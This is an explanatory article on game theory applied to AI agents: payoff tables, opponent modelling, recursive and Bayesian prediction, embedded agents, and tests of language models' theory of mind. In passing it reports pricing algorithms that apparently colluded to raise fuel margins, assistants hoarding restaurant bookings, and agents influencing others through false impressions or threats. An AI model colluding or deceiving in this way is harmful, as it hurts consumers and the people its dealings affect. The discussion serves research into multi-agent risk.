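# How AI agents predict, coordinate with and manipulate one another

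## What does it mean for one AI agent to act strategically toward another?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include trading programs, self-driving cars and software assistants that book, buy and negotiate for their users. When agents interact, the result of one agent's action depends partly on what the others do, and their actions may depend on what they predict the first agent will do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected these interactions to become common because agents that act and adapt on their own have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person.

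An agent acts strategically toward another when its choice depends on a prediction of what the other will do. How it uses that prediction depends on the agent's goals. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. According to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the players' choices may add up to an outcome that none of them intended. This applies to machines as much as to people.

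### Best response and the stag hunt

An agent's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by that agent's own goals. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. Its best response is the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average utility across everything the other agents might do, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is.

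The standard illustration goes back to a remark of Rousseau's about hunters, and *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) attached numbers to it. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is the utility of the agent choosing the row, and the second is the other agent's.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
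|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two coding agents would be in this position if each could either tidy its own part of the code or start moving a shared program to a new data format, which is wasted effort unless both do it.

Suppose the row agent assigns probability p to the other agent hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected utility of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, while hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other agent does. So hunting stag is better only if 4p > 3, or p > 0.75. An agent that has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at 0.5, expects a utility of 2 from hunting stag and hunts hare instead, although both agents would do better hunting stag together.

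A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, because neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each agent hunts stag with probability 0.75, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare, but they earn only 3 each on average. The agents can't tell from the table which equilibrium they are in. Skyrms concluded that rational players can reach the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag, but need "a measure of trust to do so". Pessimism is self-fulfilling, since two agents that each expect the other to hunt hare will both hunt hare.

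Larger groups require more trust. Skyrms took up David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If a hunt needs nine others, each of whom independently turns up with probability q, then q⁹ must exceed 0.75, so q must be above about 0.97. With 999 others, q must be above 0.9997.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, an agent's best choice depends on what it predicts the other agent will do, but in a prisoner's dilemma where the agents meet only once, its best choice is the same whatever it predicts. The payoffs below come from New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* and are common in the research literature.

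| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected utility of 3p, and defecting has an expected utility of 5p + 1(1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting is better by p + 1, so it is the best response to every prediction. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

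Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could soon reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Each user gains from having such an assistant, whatever the others do, but if everyone has one, nobody can get a table.

### One prediction, two uses

Agents' interests can be common, opposed or mixed. Agents have common interests when they rank all outcomes identically, like two robots that a single owner has sent to do one job. Hammond and colleagues apply this strictly, so two agents that want the same prize do not have common interests if only one can win it. Interests are opposed when any gain to one agent is an equal loss to the other. All other cases are mixed-motive games, which include nearly all real dealings between agents with different owners. The prisoner's dilemma is one example. The stag hunt is strictly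 another, because a hunter left alone with the stag gets 0 while the other gets 3, but it is close to a common-interest game because both hunters agree on the best outcome.

How an agent uses a prediction depends on how its payoffs relate to the other agent's, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two agents each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the reverse. Suppose the mismatcher has learned, correctly, that the matcher shows heads 90% of the time. It shows tails and wins an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a round, which the matcher loses. If only the payoffs change, so that both agents win 1 when the coins agree and lose 1 when they differ, the same forecast leads the agent to show heads, and each agent wins an average of 0.8 a round. The agent predicts equally well in both games, so its payoffs alone determine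 whether that skill makes it a better partner or a more dangerous rival.

Being predictable helps an agent work with a partner but can hurt it against an opponent. In the version of the game where interests are opposed, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, which keeps the average result at zero whatever the other agent does. Hammond and colleagues note that in a two-player game of pure opposition, an equilibrium policy guarantees its payoff against any opponent, so a developer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. With common or mixed interests, there are often many incompatible equilibria, and an agent that performs perfectly with its training partners can fail with a stranger.

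### Influence and side effects

So far each agent has taken the other's behaviour as given and adapted to it. An agent can also choose an action to influence what the other does, if the other can observe something before it acts.

If one agent moves first in the stag hunt and the other can see its move, the first should hunt the stag. The second then gets 4 for joining and 3 for not joining, so it joins, and both get their best outcome. In matching pennies, the agent that visibly moves first is certain to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving first achieves nothing, because the second agent defects either way. Whether an agent can gain by influencing another depends on the other's best responses, so influence also requires prediction. Besides a visible first move, influence can take the form of an argument, a false impression or a threat.

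An agent influences another strategically when it picks an action to get a particular response from the other. A useful test is whether it would have picked the same action had the other's response been fixed in advance. If so, any effect on the other agent is a side effect. Hammond and colleagues recount a 2011 case in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon adjusted their prices in response to one another until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Each bot drove the other's price up, but neither set its own price for that purpose.

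The test is hard to apply because training can reward an action for how other agents react to it, even if nothing inside the system is recognisable as a plan. Hammond and colleagues raise this problem for simple trading algorithms, to which it is hard to ascribe any intent. For a product that thousands of people use, the harm may be the same whether or not the agent acts strategically, but the remedy differs. Better rules for responding to prices would have stopped the textbook bots, but would do little about an agent that profits from the price rise.

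### Trained policies and language-model agents

Experiments on these questions use two quite different kinds of AI agent. The first kind, trained by reinforcement learning, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. The experimenter writes the reward and so knows what the agent was trained to increase. The agent may still behave oddly in situations unlike its training, but the experimenter has a definite utility to compare its behaviour with.

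The intentions of language-model agents are harder to identify. A large language model, which has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, makes the agent's choices, usually with access to tools and a memory of the interaction. A few sentences in a prompt usually set its goal. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) contrasts this with an older tradition of agent design, in which programmers wrote an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate components that anyone could inspect. An observer can only infer a language-model agent's intentions from its behaviour.

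No prompt settles every trade-off, so models decide some by their own preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, without telling them how much risk to take. Every model was averse to risk, though how averse varied between developers. The models mostly chose coherently, ranking assets consistently and turning down options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it. Each choice was a single unit of output, with no room for deliberation, so the results may not fully apply to agents that reason at length before acting.

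An agent's default attitude to risk affects its choices when a game's payoffs are money or points rather than utilities. If an agent's utility is the square root of its points, then in the stag hunt it compares 2p with about 1.73 and hunts stag only if p is above roughly 0.87. When p is between 0.75 and 0.87, this agent hunts hare, while a risk-neutral agent with the same payoff table and the same prediction hunts stag.

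Concern for others has a larger effect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes an agent's utility with a formula. Without its terms for inequality and the environment, the formula is (1 − *a*) times the agent's own payoff plus *a* times the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *a*), so cooperating is better once *a* exceeds 0.4. Against a defector, it is better once *a* exceeds 0.2. An agent that gives more than 40% of its weight to the other's payoff therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so it is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the prompt calls the game one.

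Nobody can infer a from a single action. An agent that cooperates may care about the other, may hope for something in return, or may have misjudged the other. An agent that takes what it can may simply have failed to look ahead. Abels and colleagues removed one of these unknowns by telling the model which rule its partner would follow. They then estimated the preferences together with several kinds of imperfect choice, such as short-sightedness, a habit of repeating the last action, and noise. For example, an agent in the stag hunt with p at 0.9 values stag at 3.6 and hare at 3. Under the choice rule they use, with its precision parameter set at 1 on these payoffs, noise still leads that agent to hunt hare about 35% of the time.

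One study ran three open models through three games about shared resources and contributions, and through fifteen tests of economic preference, ten established and five new. Preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but preferences estimated from one game did help predict play in another. Telling a model to adopt a persona, such as one that cares about the environment, shifted its estimated priorities broadly in the intended direction, with exceptions that depended on the model and the game. The models therefore seem to have something stable enough to call a preference, but asking them to choose in a questionnaire is a poor way to measure it.

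In theory, multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number doesn't change the best strategy. With payoffs ten times as large, the stag hunt condition becomes 40p > 30 and the threshold stays at 0.75. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this by having five commercial models each play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, with penalties scaled by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation nevertheless shifted substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty shown was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

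The models may have misread the table of penalties as a table of rewards, so that result doesn't show that they prefer small numbers. The researchers checked that their logs scored the game correctly, but this doesn't establish that the models understood it. The wording around the payoffs also seems to matter. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that cooperation rises by about 31 percentage points when the prompt describes sharing between friends instead of a business deal, with identical payoffs. That estimate relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, without new runs, so it deserves little weight on its own. Han and colleagues' experiment is much stronger evidence, and it is enough reason to doubt that a cooperation rate from a single payoff table and a single prompt predicts what a model will do elsewhere.

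### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether the agents were meant to cooperate and how closely their objectives align.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In the survey's own experiment, one language model was trained on American driving rules, which tell cars to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two models drove together in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

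The survey uses "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other, even if no agent is hostile. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and overfishing are both examples. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or the burden of pollution, even the best of fifteen models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

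In collusion, the problem is that the agents cooperate. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found margins 28% higher after adoption in markets with two competitors, which they take as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. For the stations, this is the cooperative cell of the prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 3, but the table leaves out the drivers who pay for the higher margins.

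Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, goes further. It treats miscoordination as a technical fault that measures such as shared communication standards can address, and conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising utility. It claims that under certain conditions agents will "inevitably gravitate" toward both despite safety training. The prisoner's dilemma table implies this for agents with fixed, selfish utilities. But the claim assumes too much about language-model agents, because training and instructions may change their utilities, and an agent that puts enough weight on the other's payoff has no reason to defect. Such concern for the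 other agent would not help the German drivers, since two pricing agents that cared about each other would collude more readily.

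## How can an agent predict what another agent will do?

To choose well in the stag hunt, an agent needs an estimate of p, the probability that the other agent hunts stag. The part of an agent that makes such estimates is called its opponent model, even when the other agent is a partner. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) treat prediction as depending on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to oneself and others. An opponent model can be much cruder than that, and the simplest kind just counts how often the other agent has taken each action.

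### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, an agent counts how often the other agent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays its best response to them. If the other agent has hunted stag in 8 of 10 rounds, p is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the agent hunts stag.

This assumes that the other agent chooses its action with the same fixed odds every round. An agent that strictly alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable, but a tally will keep putting the chance of heads at about one half. A tally also can't represent an agent that reacts to what others do. Tit-for-tat, a policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous action. A fictitious player facing it tracks only its rate of cooperation, treats that rate as fixed, and defects.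 The fictitious player gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, when it could have had 3 each time by cooperating.

Tallies also adjust slowly. If an agent cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects for good, the forecast chance of cooperation takes another 100 rounds to fall to 0.5. Counting only the last ten rounds removes most of the delay, but a ten-round tally of a fair coin is typically off by about 0.16.

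Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, point out that in games like matching pennies, fictitious play brings the agents' long-run average behaviour to the equilibrium. But average behaviour can match an equilibrium even when the agents do badly in every round. Suppose two delivery robots must leave a room through different doors, A and B, and collide if they pick the same one. Each starts with an imaginary tally of the other's past choices, 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Each expects the other at B, so both go to A and collide. The tallies are now 2 and 1.5, so both switch to B and collide again, and the pattern repeats. Over time each robot uses each door half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they collide on every attempt, whereas two robots choosing at random would get through on half of theirs.

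### Bayesian updating over a list of types

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of policies, called types, that the other agent might be following, and a prior probability for each. After each action it observes, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken that action, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the list of types for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is always-defect, tit-for-tat, and a player that cooperates with probability one half each round, and each type has a prior of one third. Both agents cooperate in the first two rounds.

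| Type | Prior | Chance of cooperating twice | Updated probability | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0, 1/3 and 1/12. Dividing these by their sum, 5/12, gives updated probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The predicted chance of cooperation in round three is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

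Unlike a tally, this forecast depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent had defected in round two, it would have seen the same moves from the other agent, but tit-for-tat would now retaliate, so the forecast chance of cooperation would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With two rounds left, the agent should therefore cooperate once more and defect only at the end, which earns an expected 2.7 + 4.6 = 7.3, compared with 4.6 + 1.4 = 6.0 for defecting in both.

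The method fails when the other agent's real policy is missing from the list. Suppose the other agent cooperates for ten rounds and then defects forever. Its first cooperation rules out always-defect, and after ten rounds the Bayesian agent is 99.9% sure that it faces tit-for-tat. The first defection rules that out too, because tit-for-tat never defects against an agent that has always cooperated. Only the coin-flipping policy is left, so the Bayesian agent predicts cooperation with probability 0.5 from then on, however many more defections it sees.

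Some types also look alike unless the agent does something to tell them apart. If the list included an agent that always cooperates, a partner that also always cooperated could never tell it from tit-for-tat. The partner would have to defect to find out, and would lose several rounds of cooperation if the other agent retaliated.

### Recursive reasoning

Agents that meet for the first time have no history to base predictions on, but each can still consider what the other would choose if it were also thinking about the game. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* uses level-k reasoning because two agents that choose simultaneously must each guess the other's decision. A level-k agent reasons k steps deep by choosing its best response to agents it assumes are at level k − 1.

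The usual example is the p-beauty contest, a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 agents pick at random, so their average is 50. In a large group, a level-1 agent therefore says 33.3, a level-2 agent 22.2 and a level-3 agent 14.8. Each further level multiplies the guess by two thirds, so the guesses approach 0, the game's only equilibrium. Researchers now give the game to language models too, as in one of the papers that Alon and colleagues collected.

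Reasoning through more levels doesn't always help. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average guess, if everyone else is at level 1, the winning number is 22.2, and a level-5 agent that guesses 6.6 does worse than a level-2 agent. A level-k agent assumes that all the others are exactly one level below it, which is implausible for a large group.

Cognitive hierarchy models instead assume that each agent thinks it faces agents from all the levels below its own, in proportions set by a Poisson distribution. If the average level is 1.5, a level-2 agent believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average of 40 and says 26.7. A level-3 agent says 23.9, and no agent goes below 22, however deeply it reasons. This is more plausible than answers that fall to 0, but the modeller has to know the average level, which may differ between populations.

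In matching pennies, higher levels of reasoning never converge on one choice. If a level-0 mismatcher shows heads, a level-1 matcher shows heads. A level-2 mismatcher then shows tails, a level-3 matcher shows tails, a level-4 mismatcher shows heads, and the cycle repeats. To predict such an opponent, an agent must know exactly how many steps of reasoning the opponent takes.

Quantal response models assume that an agent is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones, but doesn't execute its choice perfectly, as we have assumed so far. In the common logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to λ times its expected utility, where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows its behavior approaches the best response. The noisy stag hunter described earlier, which hunted hare 35% of the time, followed this rule with λ = 1.

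An agent that knows its partner is noisy should allow for it, but in the stag hunt doing so can prevent cooperation. If the partner hunts stag 65% of the time, the agent's own noisy response is to hunt stag about 40% of the time. The partner anticipates this and drops to about 20%, and repeating this reasoning leads both to hunt stag only 6% of the time. At λ = 1 this is the only quantal response equilibrium, the point at which each agent's noisy response fits the other's. At λ = 5, where choices are more precise, cooperation is again possible, with an equilibrium in which both hunt stag 99% of the time. A fairly small loss of precision, or just the expectation of one, can therefore eliminate the outcome both agents prefer.

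The precision λ is hard to estimate separately from the stakes, since multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Noisy agents should therefore play differently when the stakes change. This can't fully explain Han and colleagues' result on payoff scaling. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the logit rule implies that every model will cooperate less at higher stakes, but some of their models cooperated more.

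Interactive POMDPs combine recursion and observation. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, a review of multi-agent learning, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain that such an agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. In the interactive version, a state includes the other agents' beliefs and ways of choosing, and those beliefs may be about the first agent.

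Suppose a warehouse robot knows that aisle 4 is blocked and plans to use aisle 5. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a second robot also knows, in which case that robot will want aisle 5 too. That puts the risk that they meet at 30%. But a second robot that knows may also expect the first in aisle 5 and wait. If it would wait half the time, the risk falls to 15%. The first robot can only estimate the risk correctly by modelling what the second believes about the first.

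The amount of computation grows quickly with each level of nesting. With ten candidate models of the other agent at each level, three levels involve 1,000 combinations and six levels involve a million, and each new observation can change the weight on all of them. The nesting also has to stop somewhere, normally at an agent that doesn't model anyone. Two agents that both reason three levels deep will each wrongly assume that the other reasons only two levels deep.

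### Learned neural models

A neural network can learn to predict other agents from records of their behavior. It takes the history so far as input and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network to put more probability on the actions the agents took next. Nobody has to list the possible types of agent or choose a depth of reasoning for them.

Such a network learns something close to Bayesian updating, with the training data as the prior. If a third of the training records came from always-defect agents, a third from tit-for-tat agents and a third from coins, the forecast that minimises the usual training loss after two rounds of mutual cooperation is again 0.9. The network also has a similar weakness to Bayesian updating. If the records had contained no coins, the network would never have seen an agent cooperate with a cooperator and then defect. It would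 still output a forecast for that history, but nothing in training would have made the forecast accurate.

Language-model agents have a predictor of this kind built in, trained mostly on human text. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper mostly from researchers at Google, distinguishes what a model has stored in its weights from what it infers from the text in its context. Inferring from context lets a model adapt to an unfamiliar agent within a single conversation. The paper calls it an open problem whether training can make a model forecast this way as reliably as proper Bayesian updating. A model that fits recent behaviour too closely will still fail once the other agent changes.

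### Using oneself as the model

An agent can also ask what it would do in the other's place. This needs no data about the other agent and works in situations new to both, but it assumes the two are alike in whatever matters for the choice.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons why AI agents will often be alike. They may be copies or descendants of the same base model, or they may have separately learned similar solutions to similar tasks. The researchers measure likeness by how much an agent can infer about the rest of the world from its beliefs about its own policy. Suppose an agent thinks that it and a sibling model are each equally likely to be cooperators or defectors, with a 45% chance that both are cooperators, a 45% chance that both are defectors, and a 10% chance that they differ. Before it learns anything about itself, it puts the sibling's chance of cooperating at 50%. Once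 it learns that it is a cooperator, that chance rises to 0.45/0.5 = 90%.

The shortcut fails when the agents differ in a way that they can't detect by examining themselves. In Hammond and colleagues' ambulance experiment, each of the two driving models would have expected the other to pull over to the same side of the road as itself. Differences in goals or private information cause the same problem. For example, a seller that imagines itself as the buyer still has to guess what the buyer can afford.

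### Why two learning agents may never predict each other

All of these methods have trouble predicting an agent that is itself learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation keeps earning the same average reward. Another learner breaks that assumption because its policy changes as it gains experience. Each of the robots at the two doors would have chosen correctly if the other had stayed put.

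Bayesian agents are better placed, because the types they consider can include learning rules as well as fixed habits. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game indefinitely, know their own payoffs, and best-respond to their beliefs about one another's policies. They proved that if those beliefs are compatible with the policies the others actually follow, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. Their earlier version required beliefs to contain "a grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the policy the other actually follows.

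An agent can forecast well over time even if it initially gives the truth a small probability. In a bound that Meulemans and colleagues use, the expected total forecasting loss over all time is at most −log *w*, where *w* is the prior probability of the truth. This limit is about 1.1 for a prior of one third and only about 13.8 for a prior of one in a million. So an agent can consider a very long list of types, as long as the list includes the right one. Even then, the equilibrium result depends on the game going on indefinitely. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that with a long but finite horizon, the same condition doesn't guarantee play close to an equilibrium.

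It is harder to make sure that the list includes the other agent's actual strategy. Foster and Young explain an objection by the economist John Nachbar. Suppose two players of matching pennies care only about the current round and don't know each other's exact payoffs. Each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and updates its estimate as they play. In almost every round, that estimate makes one side of the coin at least slightly better, so the player shows that side for certain. Over time it switches between the two sides. So neither player randomises at fixed odds, which is the only behaviour the other's list allows for.

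Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if agent 2 adds agent 1's actual policy to its list, its beliefs change, and so may its best response. Agent 1's list may not include agent 2's new policy, and if agent 1 adds it, agent 1's best response may change too, so the problem can repeat. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to contain the agents that reason with them.

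Foster and Young went further and proved that in some games no learning rule works, Bayesian or otherwise. Their example is a version of matching pennies played for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If only A shows heads, A buys B a coke, and if only B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

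Suppose that both players predict well. If A's forecast makes it show tails for certain, B will see this coming and show heads for certain, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same happens whenever both are certain of what to do, so at least one of them must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if its two options are worth exactly the same to it. Say that after ten rounds B expects heads from A with probability 0.127. Then B is indifferent only if

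0.127 × *u*(cone) + 0.873 × *u*(chips) = 0.127 × *u*(coke) + 0.873 × *u*(shake),

where *u* is B's utility for each result, including the cost of buying a treat for A. B's tastes were fixed before the game began, and only finitely many forecasts are possible after ten rounds. If tastes can take any value in a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. In each round, then, at least one player is forecasting badly.

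This version covers players who ignore the future, a case for which the economist James Jordan had already used the same kind of argument. The full theorem also covers players who care about future payoffs. It applies to two-player games of pure opposition in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. Each player's payoffs are then shifted by small random amounts that only that player knows. For almost all such payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecasting error never goes to zero and play never settles near an equilibrium. This holds for any learning rules based on observed actions.

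*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* proves less than its title suggests. According to the published abstract, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which could be a small fraction. For games in general, Foster and Young show only that failure has some positive probability, because random changes to the payoffs might produce a game like matching pennies. The proof also assumes perfect rationality. An agent that follows the logit rule randomises even when it isn't exactly indifferent, so the step that requires an exact tie fails. Real agents are too noisy for the theorem to apply directly, but it suggests that forecasting gets harder when both sides are good at it and each gains from surprising the other.

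*Collective motion of predictive swarms* simulated agents that competed for a resource and acted on forecasts. Even a little forecasting made the group unlikely to settle down. When a few predictive agents were placed among many simpler ones, they did well, and the more predictive they were, the more they gained. But when many agents were predictive, the more predictive ones got less of the resource. This is one simple model, though the paper predicts the same instability wherever strongly linked forecasters have conflicting interests.

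### An agent that predicts itself as part of the world

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to different environments and treats its own policy as separate from them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is the wrong starting point, because the environment contains other agents that are predicting what the agent will do. Their embedded Bayesian agent instead assigns probabilities to whole "universes", each of which specifies how everything behaves, including the agent itself.

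At each step, the agent uses its current probabilities over possible universes to estimate the future reward from each action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It then updates on having taken that action, raising the probability of universes in which it was likely to act that way. It observes what happens and updates again. Since a universe can contain other agents with beliefs about this one, a single set of probabilities covers what they will do, what they expect of it, and what it will do itself. If the agent assigns the true universe a nonzero probability, its forecasts of itself and of everyone else converge to the truth.

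The true universe still has to be on the list. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the classic attempt at a complete list. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. But no program can run AIXI, so its list omits worlds that contain a second AIXI. Earlier work got around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even if those programs consult the same oracle. It randomises some answers to avoid the paradox of a program that asks what it will do and then does the opposite. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents, and also construct an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor that can reason about agents that use the same predictor. They prove that either construction puts the agents' own universe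 on the list. Each agent's model already takes the others' models into account, which avoids an endless regress of models of models.

This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem, which covers almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, because a list of programs, even an infinite one, can specify only a negligible share of those payoffs.

Predicting oneself also changes what counts as a best response. The agent that gave a 0.9 probability to its sibling's policy matching its own would treat its choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma as evidence of what the sibling will do. It expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates, although defecting is the best response in standard game theory. Critics of this evidential reasoning object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the sibling's, and that defecting earns more whatever the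 sibling does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the agent is part of the world rather than intervening from outside, so ignoring the evidence in its own choice only makes its forecasts worse. Whether this reasoning helps the agent depends on whether the likeness is real. If the sibling in fact cooperates half the time regardless, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3.

The theory also allows agents to stay wrong, because convergence guarantees accurate forecasts only of what happens, not of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An agent may believe that any departure from its habits leads to disaster, so it never tests that belief. Meulemans and colleagues show that embedding can make this worse, since the agent may take its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. For any fixed policy and any fixed environment without randomness,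 some set of beliefs makes that policy the embedded best response. Deliberate random exploration can correct such beliefs, but it may do lasting harm.

The largest gap is between the proof and anything engineers could build. The agents are incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that a practical approximation, such as a neural network, will probably lose the grain of truth. Nobody knows whether its forecasts would then get slightly worse or fail badly. The proof also requires all the agents to share the same oracle or universal predictor, whose answers are consistent because they were worked out in advance. Agents from rival developers would have no such thing in common, so they would have to work out from each other's behaviour much of what it settles beforehand.

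## How well do current language models predict other agents and act on the prediction?

An agent benefits from predicting another agent accurately only if it acts on the prediction. In people, prediction and action usually go together, so psychologists can test theory of mind by asking questions. The classic Sally-Anne test asks a child where a girl will look for a toy that someone moved while she was out of the room. Researchers have mostly tested language models in the same way. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, objected that a model can answer such questions correctly and then fail to use the answer when it acts. They use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict another agent and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own actions well to that agent.

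### Measuring prediction and action separately

Suppose two agents interact for T rounds. Let a₁, …, a_T be the other agent's actions and â₁, …, â_T the predicted ones. The literal error is

*L* = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T)),

where D is a measure of distance and φ converts actions into whatever the test is about, such as goals or beliefs. In the paper's experiments φ leaves the actions as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

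The functional measure is regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best policy against this particular partner:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over the T rounds,

where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best policy. Predictions don't appear in this formula, so an agent can have zero regret without ever forming one. Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that always best-responds to the model's predictions. If that number is low and the model's own regret is high, the model predicted well and failed to use the prediction.

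Low literal error doesn't guarantee low regret, even for an agent that uses its predictions, because some errors lower its payoff more than others. If the other player in the stag hunt has a 0.8 chance of choosing stag, an agent that predicts 0.95 is off by 15 percentage points but still correctly hunts stag. An agent that predicts 0.7 is off by only 10 points but hunts hare, which earns 3 instead of an expected 3.2.

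### Rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that never changes

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best policy scores 1 in every round. They compared the models with a simple learning program that keeps a table of what has followed each pair of moves.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions |
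|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

LLAMA-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, almost always predicted its opponent's next move, yet won only about 0.03 a round on average, roughly what random play would earn. The early models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the game's equilibrium and, as in matching pennies, it is safe against any opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept that this strategy makes sense when every player is optimal, but point out that most partners aren't. If an opponent has played rock for fifty rounds, an agent that still plays scissors a third of the time gives up much of what it could win to protect itself against exploitation that isn't happening.

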